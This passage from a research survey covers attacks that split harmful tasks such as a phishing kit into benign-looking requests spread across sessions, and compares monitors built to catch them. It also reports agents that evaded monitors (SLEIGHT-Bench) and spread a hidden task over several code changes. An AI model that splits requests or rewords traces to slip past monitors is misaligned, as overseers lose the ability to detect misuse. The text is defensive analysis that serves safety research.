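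*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) divided two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an improvised incendiary device, into parts and varied only how the parts reached the model. Each of nine models received the parts all in one message, one after another in a single session, and in separate sessions. Isak and Dressman ran every combination of model, task and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run counted as a success if GPT-4.1 gave its results at least half the points on a checklist.

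Average success was 18.7% when the parts were sent in one message, 26% when they were sent separately in one session, and 37.4% when they were spread over many sessions. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Separation alone therefore doubled the success rate, even though the parts were already worded to look harmless. Keeping the parts in one session removed about 60% of that increase. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts became more separate.

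The averages hide large differences between models. Isak and Dressman found that separation produced no meaningful rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Their scores for individual checklist items imply the same for GPT-5.6-sol, which never earned enough points to pass, however the requests were delivered. But a model that resists one set of divided tasks can evidently fail on another, since GPT-5.6-sol completed 48% of the divided tasks in DecompBench. The two studies used different tasks and software, and Isak and Dressman reached the models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product that may have added its own safeguards.

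Only the phishing kit is software, and the models differed greatly on it. GPT-5-mini produced a fake login page in 82% of its runs across the three forms of delivery, while five of the nine models did so in 8% or fewer. Some models also earned points for a quality of the login page in runs that had produced no page. Those points alone weren't enough to pass, but they could have raised a borderline run above the threshold. The threshold of half the points was a convention, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge, and a phishing kit that met it wouldn't necessarily work.

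Steinberg and Gal made a similar comparison by giving agents the same three tickets in one continuous session. The share of attacks that produced exploitable code fell from 86% to 63% for GPT 5.3 and from 59% to 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell only from 62% to 60% for GPT 5.4 and hardly changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents. For the four agents with results for both divided and whole requests, these drops amount to between 4% and 35% of the gap between the two, so Steinberg and Gal's statement that a shared session closes about half of the gap seems too high.

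In both experiments, models with every request in their context still helped in many cases. Session history lets a model connect the parts, but a model focused on the current request may not. Neither experiment shows how well a separate system would detect such connections if that were its only job. Isak and Dressman also built a detector for that purpose, as did Brown and colleagues.

### How close the tasks come to malware

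Of the six studies, only *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) deals entirely with malicious software. It covers 13 categories, including ransomware, keyloggers and remote access tools. The researchers used a language model to generate more than 10,000 malicious prompts, about a third of which are conversations with several messages. They tested 20 models on 400 of the prompts and measured how often each model rejected them.

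Rejection rates ranged from 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 54.5% (Amazon Nova Pro) for closed models, and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open-weight models. Half the weight in these averages comes from logic bombs, malicious code that waits for a trigger, which models rejected less often. On the other half, which mixes categories, closed models' rejection rates ranged from 15.5% to 66.0%.

The averages also combine single messages with conversations, so they don't measure the effect of dividing a request. Zhou and colleagues also report separate figures for each, which come closer to measuring that effect. GPT-4o's rejection rate, for example, was 45 percentage points lower for conversations than for single-message jailbreaks.

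Many messages in the conversations aren't benign, so even the conversations don't test decomposition alone. Zhou and colleagues labelled each message on a four-level scale from benign to openly malicious, taking into account the conversation up to that point, and the messages are spread evenly across the levels. They also added jailbreak techniques to about half of the conversations. Much of MoCHA therefore tests gradual escalation, and a better filter on single messages might stop some of it. Zhou and colleagues found that training open-weight models on similar prompts raised the models' rejection rates.

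Studies in which the parts look more innocent have less to do with malware. In DecompBench, only 5 of the 101 templates concern code and supply chains, though some of the others involve software such as ransomware. Nearly half of the finished tasks involve financial crime or tampering with records. Refusals fell in all eight categories, which gives some reason to expect the same for malicious code. Brown and colleagues' main results concern biology. The uplift was smaller on their 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models initially refused fewer of them. Those questions test what a model knows about tools and attacks, and a model could answer them correctly without being able to write the software.

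A fall in refusals also does not show that the answers can be assembled into a working malicious program. The parts have to be correct, fit together and run on somebody else's computer, possibly despite security software. Zhou and colleagues never ran the code their models wrote. Jones and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to judge theirs because it would have cost too much for experts to check 12,000 outputs. Steinberg and Gal ran their code, but to exploit planted flaws. The closest test of assembly is still the one by Sun and colleagues, which used small synthetic tasks.

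None of these experiments compares whole and divided requests for a realistic malicious program with many components while also measuring what an unrestricted model could do alone and testing the resulting code. Such a study would be dangerous to publish in full, which may be one reason none exists. Records of real misuse fill only some of the gap. It is fairly safe to conclude that dividing a malicious project can get more of it past a model's refusals, but how much more often this leads to usable malware is unknown.

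Many of the tested models are now old. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 and Llama 2, and the closed models in MoCHA, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The newest model in Brown and colleagues' main experiment is GPT-5, from 2025. The percentages in these three studies are best treated as historical results. Steinberg and Gal tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, but newer versions have replaced those too.

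DecompBench provides the best evidence about newer models. Dividing requests reduced refusals by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol from more than 90% to about 15%. None of the six studies tested a Fable model, whose separate classifiers might stop more of the individual parts.

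## Tests of monitors and training that follow a session

Models often kept helping with a harmful task split into benign requests, even when all the requests were in one session. Developers can train the model to connect the requests, or use a separate monitor to do so.

### How a session-level monitor works

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the session it reads, at which messages it produces a score, and how it turns the text into a score. The monitor raises a flag the first time its score reaches the threshold. In deployment, the flag would end the session before the agent carried out the action it had just announced.

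The simplest monitors check each message separately. The classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* checks an answer together with its input, so it helps against decomposition only if that input includes the earlier parts of the task. A full session-level monitor reads everything from the first message to the current one.

Monitors commonly keep track of a session in one of two ways. The first is to reread the whole session for each new score, which keeps every detail but takes more computation as the session grows. In a session of 30 messages, a monitor that reads each message once does 30 readings, whereas one that rereads the session at every message does 1 + 2 + … + 30, or 465. The second is to keep a compact record, update it after each message and discard the text. This takes about the same computation for each message, but the monitor can't recover a detail that the record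 left out.

The monitor can raise a flag only when it produces a score. If it scores only the agent's messages, it can't flag a user's request until the agent has replied. Scoring the user's messages too lets it flag a request before the agent replies.

Some monitors read the conversation and estimate what the user's tasks are meant to achieve together, while others use it as background for judging whether the agent's current action is harmful. This difference had a large effect in tests by Pramod and colleagues.

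### Training the model to notice

Zhou and colleagues trained nine small open-weight coding models on about 10,000 prompts from MoCHA, their collection of malicious coding requests, and tested them on 400 others. The models' average rejection rate rose from about 22% to 48%. The best model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, went from 49% to 80%. Adding a safety instruction to that model's standing instructions, without any training, raised its rate only to 56%.

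Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of malicious code. When Zhou and colleagues left logic bombs out of the training data, the same Qwen model's rejection rate for them still rose from 38% to 71%. But the trained models still accepted more than half of the malicious prompts on average.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from detecting harmful intent as it accumulated. Many of MoCHA's prompts are openly suspicious, so a model could improve a good deal just by recognising malicious wording more often.

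The harm to honest users is also uncertain. The models' average scores on standard programming exercises changed by less than four percentage points in either direction. Those exercises contain nothing suspicious, so they test whether a model can still write code, but not whether it has begun to refuse people who build security tools.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, addressed over-refusal more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment of the conversation before each reply, and then to answer fully, answer with caution or decline. The training data included 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the model without this training and 31.4% for the best alternative defence. The trained model still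 complied with 93.3% of requests in over-refusal tests.

That is a good result for such a small model, but the attacks were chat jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a harmful answer. Someone who divides a harmful software project into benign requests may never ask for one.

### Keeping a compact record

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a separate monitor with a compact memory. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ, that represents its apparent intent. A recurrent network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, combines this with its record of the conversation so far:

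*h*ₜ = RNN(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ).

The record *h* stays the same size however long the conversation gets. The network learns how much of the old record to keep and how much to replace. A classifier then takes both the record and the current message as input, so a single blatant request can still trigger a flag.

The researchers, who work at the security company Highflame, tested the monitor on 210 jailbreak conversations and 800 benign ones. It detected 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its flags were correct, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the benign conversations. It took 19 milliseconds per message. The best of the nine other systems detected 61% of the jailbreaks.

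One comparison suggests that more history can sometimes make a monitor worse. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.51 when given the last five messages and 0.42 when given the whole conversation. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signs of an attack.

DeepContext first correctly flagged a conversation after an average of 4.2 user messages, and the median conversation had seven. The conversations weren't labeled with the point at which they became harmful, so the average doesn't show whether the flags came in time. The few false alarms included complex conversations about calling software functions, and the researchers suspect that the monitor sometimes flags conversations as attacks because they are technically complex. That would be a serious weakness in a monitor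 for coding agents, because their ordinary sessions contain many such calls.

A recurrent network's record is hard for a person to interpret. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses three signals intended to make the accumulated risk more explicit. The first measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. The second tracks how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each entity, such as a person or organisation. The third rises as the model refuses less often.

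The simplest version takes a weighted average of the three signals. The test set consisted of synthetic eight-message conversations, with each harmful one paired with a benign one on a similar topic. The weighted average had an AUC of only 0.598, and at a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate validation set, it flagged two thirds of the benign ones. It did especially badly on conversations that gathered facts about a person, because the benign versions discussed famous people and contained more recognisable names. The refusal signal was also questionable, since it relied on keywords and agreed with another classifier's labels on only 11.5% of 200 sampled messages.

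A small recurrent network that learned to combine the signals did far better, with an AUC of 0.993 and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. But GPT-4o-mini, which read and judged the whole conversation, had an AUC of 1.0. Since a cheap general model made no ranking errors, the conversations are probably too easy to reveal much about difficult cases.

The learned monitor also performed worse on types of attack that were not in its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types and tested it on a fifth, the average AUC was about 0.65. They obtained an AUC of 0.919 on conversations written by people, but the harmful and benign conversations came from different collections, so the monitor may have relied on differences between the collections other than harmfulness.

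### A benchmark that measures timing

These tests mostly measure whether a monitor flags a harmful session at all. Pramod and colleagues also measured when the flag comes, testing 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, or traces, of agents at work. The decomposition part has 582 harmful traces, 583 benign ones, 582 more harmful traces with benign requests mixed in, and 1,644 in which the agent refuses partway through. The other 2,828 traces concern prompt injection.

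The user's requests in the decomposition traces come from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and made up the result of every tool call. The researchers told Gemma the user's harmful goal so that its replies would make sense, but this could have left clues in the text. When they rewrote 50 traces without telling it the goal, one monitor's performance hardly changed, which makes such clues less likely.

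A monitor gets credit for a harmful trace only if its first flag falls in the harm window. The window starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the action that carries out the overall goal. Claude Opus 5, which was not told the goal, marked the start of each window. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 traces, which left 1,059 for the timing test.

The table shows results for four monitors, all run on Gemma 4. Recall and timing credit are each the monitor's best at any threshold that flagged no more than 10% of benign traces.

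| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | Timing credit | AUC on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 |
| The whole session so far | The intention behind the tasks | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 |
| The whole session so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 |
| Quotations from the session | How suspicious the agent's conduct is | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 |

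The clearest evidence that session history helps comes from two monitors that judge the agent's current action. With Gemma, the one that reads only the current message catches 78% of harmful traces, and the one that reads the whole session catches 94%. On all nine models that ran both the single-message monitor and the monitor that judges intention from the whole session, the latter had a higher AUC, by 0.033 to 0.089.

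Still, 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory on tasks whose parts are supposed to look harmless. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and in most of these traces the agent eventually does something recognisably harmful, such as entering an account without permission. If a coding agent only wrote ordinary functions, this monitor would have much less to detect, and memory might then give a larger advantage, though the benchmark can't measure how much larger.

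Every prompt injection trace contains a malicious instruction, including the benign traces, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that obeyed from one that didn't, and its AUC is close to chance. Asking the monitor about the agent's action solves most of this problem and barely reduces its performance on decomposition.

### Why a good detector gets little timing credit

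The monitor that judges intention from the whole session has an AUC of 0.960 and a recall of 0.956, but its timing credit is only 0.166. This is possible because AUC and recall don't depend on where in a trace the monitor raises a flag. AUC is calculated from the highest score the monitor gave to any message in each trace. A monitor that flagged every harmful trace at the first message and flagged no benign traces would have perfect AUC and recall, but almost no timing credit.

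Pramod and colleagues also ran this monitor at a threshold they had set in advance on a separate sample of benign traces. It flagged 89% of the harmful traces before the window opened, 4% inside it and 1% after it closed, and missed the other 6%. The figure of 0.166 comes instead from the threshold that gave the best result on the timing measure.

Much of the shortfall arises because the monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's. It often flags the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, but the window for credit opens with the agent's reply, so a flag one message early gets no credit. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the timing credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the 0.433 of the monitor that judges actions.

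The best result on Gemma, 0.495, came from a two-stage monitor. One model call picks out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second call gives the score after reading only those quotations and the user's first message. On another model, Qwen3.6, a different action-judging monitor reached 0.538. So even the best monitors placed their first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful traces, and most of their other flags were also early.

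These best figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. When they repeated the exercise 500 times with thresholds fixed in advance, the two-stage monitor's average fell to 0.359. The average for the monitor that reads the whole session and judges the current action fell to 0.260, below the 0.327 for the monitor that reads a single message. Recall barely changed. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that session history improves detection, but weak that it improves timing.

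### What the early flags mean

An early flag could be a guess, or it could be a response to something the label didn't cover. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as writing a deceptive message that the agent would send later. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The other had no apparent basis.

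Most of these flags were therefore reasonable warnings. The labelling rules exclude preparation because an unsent draft has harmed nobody. The position of the label is also debatable. A second model labelled 40 of the traces and chose exactly the same opening message in only 27. Also counting flags up to four messages before the window raises the two-stage monitor's credit from 0.495 to 0.633.

Penalising early flags is still reasonable, because a provider must be able to justify stopping a session, and at that point the user may have done nothing that an honest person wouldn't do. This reasoning applies less well to someone who is collecting code to use elsewhere. Their session may have no harm window, or one that opens only after the agent has delivered the useful code. A provider that wants to prevent the software from being built therefore has to act on evidence that counts as early in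 this benchmark. For that purpose, timing credit understates a monitor's value, and recall at a tolerable false-positive rate is more informative.

Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of benign traces, a loose limit that most of their monitors could meet. At a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two kinds of threat had no usable threshold on Gemma, because too many benign traces had received the highest possible score. Real misuse is rare, so providers need a false alarm rate much lower than 2%.

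Asking monitors to reason step by step didn't reliably improve AUC. On Gemma, it raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 but took 49 to 80 times as many output tokens (units of generated text). On Qwen3.6, it lowered AUC slightly and took 38 to 113 times as many tokens.

### Unrelated requests and refusals

The earlier study that introduced DecomposedHarm found that harmful tasks were harder to recognise when unrelated benign requests separated their parts. Pramod and colleagues tested this on their own monitors by inserting an unrelated benign request into about half of the gaps between a harmful task's parts, which lengthened the average harmful trace from 30 messages to 42.

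On Gemma, recall fell by only one to five percentage points, and AUC changed by no more than 0.012. Whole-session monitors seem to perform nearly as well with this much irrelevant material. But the insertions were random, and the traces were short compared with a day's work with a coding agent. A session with hundreds of benign requests and a few suspicious ones might be much harder to monitor.

The 1,644 refusal traces test for false positives. Each copies a harmful trace partway and then has the agent refuse to continue. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it never does anything harmful, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive. At thresholds meant to limit false positives to 10%, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces on most models. All of those flags were on preparatory steps before the refusal.

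The monitor that judges intention flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models with a usable threshold. It usually rated the refusal itself as alarming, at 8 or more out of 10 on nearly every model. This is understandable, since a refusal that mentions fraud seems to confirm that the user's tasks were fraudulent.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on how the provider uses it. Blocking the session would achieve nothing, because the agent had already refused. The flag may be correct as a reason to look more closely at the user, because all of these traces come from users with harmful goals. Pramod and colleagues accept that the request is grounds for suspicion, but point out that reviewers could spend the time on attacks in progress instead.

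Mistaken refusals of honest developers are more worrying. A monitor that treats refusals as evidence of bad intent would repeat the model's error, and its verdict would look like independent confirmation. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, because none of its refusal traces comes from an honest user.

### What counts as evidence of intent

Intent tracking depends on a user's purpose becoming clearer as a session goes on. Miah and colleagues give the most explicit list of cues. Their model checks for 11, including claims of authority, academic or research framing, emotional pressure, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to split up a task, and persistence after a refusal. It then makes the best cases for an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, scores each from 1 to 10, and decides what to do.

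Considering both readings is a sensible precaution against settling on the first one that comes to mind. But many of the cues concern how people argue with a model that is reluctant to help. They fit the attackers in the Talos records, who often claimed to own their targets or to have permission. A user who asks for one ordinary function after another has no reason to argue, so they would show few of these cues. They would show the cue of splitting up a task, but programmers do that every day.

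The signals that Mishra and colleagues track have innocent explanations in software work as well. A programming session moves away from its starting point as one problem leads to another. Details about a company's systems accumulate because the agent needs them. Refusals become rarer when a user explains a request that the model had misunderstood. An honest developer of remote administration software could produce all three patterns while asking for much the same components as someone building a trojan.

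Words or actions that would be unlikely from an honest user are stronger evidence. For example, the operator in the Talos records called supposed tests "attacks", and the attacker who had stolen data asked how to make money from it. A contradiction between the stated purpose and the files in the session is also stronger evidence than a change of subject. In the documented cases, the most revealing evidence tended to appear after the model had given substantial help.

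None of these tests includes a large set of legitimate sessions from security testers, malware analysts or developers of administration tools. Pramod and colleagues used ordinary multi-step tasks as their benign traces. Miah and colleagues trained on sensitive but harmless conversations, which are closer to this kind of work, but they were chats rather than software projects. The published false-positive rates may therefore understate how often intent tracking would wrongly flag these developers, who are the most likely to be misjudged.

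### Whether a later explanation should count

After a monitor has flagged a session as suspicious, the user may explain that the work is an authorised test. This explanation should change the monitor's verdict only to the extent that honest users are more likely than dishonest ones to give it.

For example, suppose the session so far suggests a 20% chance of harmful intent. If 60% of honest users in this position would offer the explanation, and so would 50% of dishonest ones, hearing it lowers the chance only to about 17%. If the user instead provides proof that 60% of honest users could supply but only 5% of dishonest ones could, the chance falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should give little weight to an unsupported claim and much more to one it can check.

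An explanation that a user gives only after the model objects is weaker evidence than the same explanation given at the start, because a dishonest user can learn from the objection what to say. If the user already has most of a dangerous program, a plausible explanation makes a harmless purpose more likely but does not change what the code can do, which is the main argument for tracking capability signals as well.

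The monitor should also keep the explanation and compare it with what follows. In the bulk email case that Talos described, the model explained away evidence that contradicted the operator's story. A monitor that reset its risk estimate after each explanation would make the same mistake, but it still has to consider explanations to avoid treating every misunderstood security tester as an attacker.

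Existing designs differ in how they treat an explanation given after a warning. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, only the first flag counts, so a later explanation has no effect. DeepContext updates its record at every message and can learn to discard older information, which might let a reassuring message cancel an earlier warning. The model trained by Miah and colleagues re-evaluates both readings each time the user writes. Mishra and colleagues recommend that a provider respond to a first warning by asking what the user intends, then add restrictions, and end the session only if the risk persists. For ambiguous code, that seems better than blocking immediately, as long as an unsupported answer isn't enough to clear the user.

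Intent tracking is therefore most useful against people who reveal their purpose, and records of real misuse suggest many do. It is a poor basis for judging someone who asks only for ordinary components and explains nothing.

### Determined adversaries and other sessions

The requests in these synthetic traces were fixed before any monitor read them, so the users don't react to the monitor, whereas a real attacker who is blocked can try something else. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark suggest a monitor will catch unintentional policy violations, but don't show how robust it is against a deliberate adversary.

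In one limited test, a model reworded parts of harmful traces that a monitor had already caught, without changing the agent's harmful actions. It had five attempts at each trace and got past the monitors in at most 5 of 40. Against the monitor that judges actions, at its normal threshold, it succeeded on 1 of 40 decomposition traces and none of the 40 injection traces. But the model could change only the wording, which put it at a serious disadvantage against a monitor that judges actions.

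Studies in which the adversary chooses the actions have found much weaker protection. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 set of 40 attacks designed to get past monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the attacks, though each was tried ten times. The adversary in these tests was the agent, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a human user who divides a task, but it shows how far detection can fall when someone designs an attack to evade a monitor.

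Every monitor in this group also stops at the end of the session. If a user spreads seven requests over seven sessions, the monitor checks each one alone and has no advantage over a filter on single requests. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about work divided among several agents, where a monitor that follows each agent separately can miss a goal that appears only in the combined record. The espionage group that Anthropic reported in 2025 divided its work among instances of Claude in this way.

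## Tests of monitors that link sessions and accounts

To judge requests that a user spread over several sessions, a provider has to store something from each session and decide later whether the stored pieces belong together. As within a single session, rereading everything is expensive, and more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that merely received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. Researchers have mostly tested monitors that keep a small part of the history, but disagree about which part to keep.

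### A buffer of each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues (2025) tested an account-level monitor, mainly on biology questions. They first measured how well a classifier could judge each request on its own. The harmful requests were parts of questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the benign ones were parts of questions on related subjects that the models answer. Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's safety classifier, had an AUC of only 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data. Similar training gave an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreak prompts, so the parts of a divided question were harder to recognise than jailbreak prompts even after training.

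The simplest account-level monitor rereads as many of a user's latest requests as fit in its context. Older requests drop out as new ones arrive, so this works only if much of the user's recent traffic is harmful. The buffer instead keeps up to 30 requests that the trained classifier scored as most harmful, however old they are. Whenever the user sends a new request, a model reads the buffer from the most to the least suspicious entry and labels the user harmful or benign. The provider refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful.

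The improvement from using the buffer depended on the model. With the trained Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for the buffer. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at classifying single requests but apparently better at detecting that several of them belonged together.

The buffer also outperformed single-request monitoring when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. Brown and colleagues set the thresholds so that each method caught 90% of harmful cases, then measured precision, the share of flags that are correct. When one request in ten was harmful, precision was 16% for single requests and 19% for the buffer. When one in a hundred was harmful, precision was 1.5% for single requests and 13% for the buffer, so 87 of every 100 flags from the buffer were still wrong. (The study calls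 this 87% a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless cases that are flagged.) The results extend to one harmful request in 4,000, where the buffer's precision was still 17%. That figure is hard to interpret because the simulated histories in the main test had at most 400 requests, so few of them would contain any harmful request at that rate.

The design assumes, as Brown and colleagues state, that harmful requests look more harmful on average than most benign ones. This assumption worked reasonably well for their biology questions, but it is less likely to hold for a software component that honest programmers also ask for. A request for such a component would score no higher than ordinary coding requests, and a harmless request that sounded worse could displace it from the buffer.

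### A limited memory compared with the whole record

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared monitoring from a limited memory with monitoring from the whole record, using a new benchmark, CSTM-Bench. Each of its two versions has 54 synthetic scenarios, 26 of them attacks and 28 benign. Attack scenarios average about 24 sessions, most of which contain nothing harmful. Half of the benign scenarios deliberately include legitimate work that resembles an attack. Many of the attacks target a company's own agents, for example to extract confidential data bit by bit. They differ from a customer's attempt to collect code, but detecting them poses much the same problem of combining weak evidence from many sessions.

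Three monitors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the scenarios. In the second version of the benchmark, another model had reworded the sessions that looked harmful on their own, and the per-session monitor no longer flagged most of them.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks found, original wording | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms on difficult benign scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
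| The whole record in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The per-session monitor's perfect recall on the original wording is less impressive because it also raised alarms on most of the difficult benign scenarios. The monitor that read the whole record did surprisingly poorly, given that no record took up more than 15% of the text the model could read at once. In six of the reworded attacks, it missed something that the per-session monitor caught. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few odd sessions among dozens of routine ones are mistaken for noise. Selecting entries first removed much of the routine material.

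Azarafrooz describes the numbers as directional. The samples are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap, every model tested came from Anthropic, and nobody tuned the instructions. The best monitor still raised false alarms on 3 of the 14 difficult benign scenarios, which would be far too many for a provider. It also missed seven reworded attacks, five of which every monitor missed.

### Magnet's inventory of capabilities

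Isak and Dressman object to any design that ranks messages by suspicion and discards the rest. A harmless component may become significant only once the user has obtained the others, perhaps weeks later, and by then the monitor may have thrown away its record of the first. Their own detector, Magnet, published in August 2026, ignores what the user said and records what the model produced. It works in four steps:

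1. Experts write a list of capabilities and group them into categories of attack. Each category specifies which capabilities the attack requires.
2. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, without the user's messages, and answers yes or no for every capability on the list.
3. The detector adds each yes to an inventory for that user and never removes one.
4. It raises an alarm when the inventory holds a set share of what any one category requires.

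If *v*ⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session *j*, the inventory after *n* sessions is

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

where ∨ means "or", so a capability counts as present if at least one session produced it. Suppose that a category requires capabilities A, B, C, D and E, and that the provider sets the alarm at four of the five.

| Session | Capabilities produced | Inventory afterwards | Share of the category |
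|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | None on the list | A | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | B and D | A, B, D | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | A again | A, B, D | 3 of 5 |
| 5 | E | A, B, D, E | 4 of 5, alarm |

No session produced more than two of the five capabilities, so a monitor that applied the same rule to single sessions would not have raised an alarm. The unrelated session and the repetition did not change the total. A reviewer can also see what triggered the alarm by looking up which four capabilities the user obtained and when. This record is easier to check than a suspicion score, and easier for a wrongly flagged customer to dispute.

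Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, which they call a compression detector, adapts the limited memory from CSTM-Bench. It keeps 20 messages instead of 50, choosing those most similar to descriptions of the listed capabilities. All three used the same expert list and language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
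|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios. On that set, Magnet would have caught 126 of the harmful scenarios, the compression detector 121 and the per-session detector 75. Joining the sessions therefore made a large difference, but the two ways of joining them differed by about five scenarios, which is too few to show that tracking capabilities works better.

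Two further tests were inconclusive. Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that extra benign sessions weaken the compression detector, but their experiment found little effect on any of the three detectors. In the test of repeated material, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% at the highest level of repetition, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results at intermediate levels were erratic, and at one level the compression detector's recall was nine percentage points higher than Magnet's.

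The comparison was also easy for a detector with an expert list. The harmful scenarios reused the phishing and incendiary-device tasks, whose parts experts can describe in advance. The benign scenarios came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Few people in those conversations were likely to be building remote administration tools or testing a company's security, so the false-positive rate of about 4% shows little about how often Magnet would flag people who do that work.

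### Intent or capability

Azarafrooz and Isak and Dressman disagree about what kind of evidence a monitor should collect. Azarafrooz argues for intent signals, on the grounds that a user's purpose is present in the prompts before any action takes place. The argument treats an attack as a chain. The goal *G* shapes the prompts *P*, the prompts shape the agent's actions *E*, and the actions leave logs *L*. Each link can lose information about the goal but can't add any, so

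I(*G*; *P*) ≥ I(*G*; *E*) ≥ I(*G*; *L*),

where I(*G*; *P*) measures how much the prompts reveal about the goal. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It implies that a monitor with the prompts has at least as much to work with as one that waits for the logs.

The inequality holds for such a chain, but real sessions often don't form one. A coding agent also reads files on the user's machine, which can reveal things about the goal that the prompts leave out, as the dataset names did in the bulk email case. The inequality also covers only how much information the prompts contain, and a monitor may find it much harder to extract the goal from carefully worded prompts than from finished code.

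Isak and Dressman argue nearly the opposite. A user can easily change a stated purpose, so if a monitor relies on it, an attacker has only one obstacle to get past, and only once. Code the model has delivered does the same thing whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. The Talos records support the first point, since unsupported claims of ownership or permission often worked. For single sessions, Pramod and colleagues similarly recommend judging the agent's actions instead of the words sent to it.

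Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, so any written specification of them is incomplete. The same applies to capability lists. Isak and Dressman compare theirs to signature-based detection, which recognises known threats precisely but misses new ones. If an expert adds a capability next year, Magnet's inventories will not show who obtained it this year unless the provider kept the old sessions and can reprocess them. Spera's algorithm also depends on a complete list.

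The other difficulty is false alarms about honest developers. One of the capabilities listed in Isak and Dressman's examples is code that sends email, which many ordinary programs include. A developer who obtained A, B, D and E for a legitimate product would set off the same alarm as the user in the table. If a category consists mainly of such common parts, the detector measures what kind of software somebody builds and provides little evidence of whether they intend to misuse it.

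This problem gets worse over time because the inventory never shrinks. Suppose an honest developer has a 5% chance each month of obtaining each of the five capabilities, independently of the others. The chance of having at least four is about 0.2% after three months and about 54% after two years. These numbers are invented, but any detector that only adds to its record will flag more honest users the longer they stay. Isak and Dressman present the permanent record as a strength, and it does help against slow attacks. A provider could let old entries expire, but it would then lose its record of the early parts of long projects, including harmful ones.

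Evidence of intent and evidence of capability are more useful together than alone. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping separate records of the two so that a provider can adjust how much weight each gets. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose one user in 10,000 is assembling malicious software, and a capability alarm has Magnet's 75% recall and a false-positive rate of about 3.6%, as estimated from the test results. About one in 480 of the users who set off the alarm would be malicious. If a reviewer then checked those users for a sign of bad intent that is ten times as common among malicious users as among honest ones, about one in 50 of those who showed it would be malicious, assuming the two signals are independent. That could justify further investigation, but banning all of them would punish about 49 honest users for each malicious one.

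### One person with many accounts

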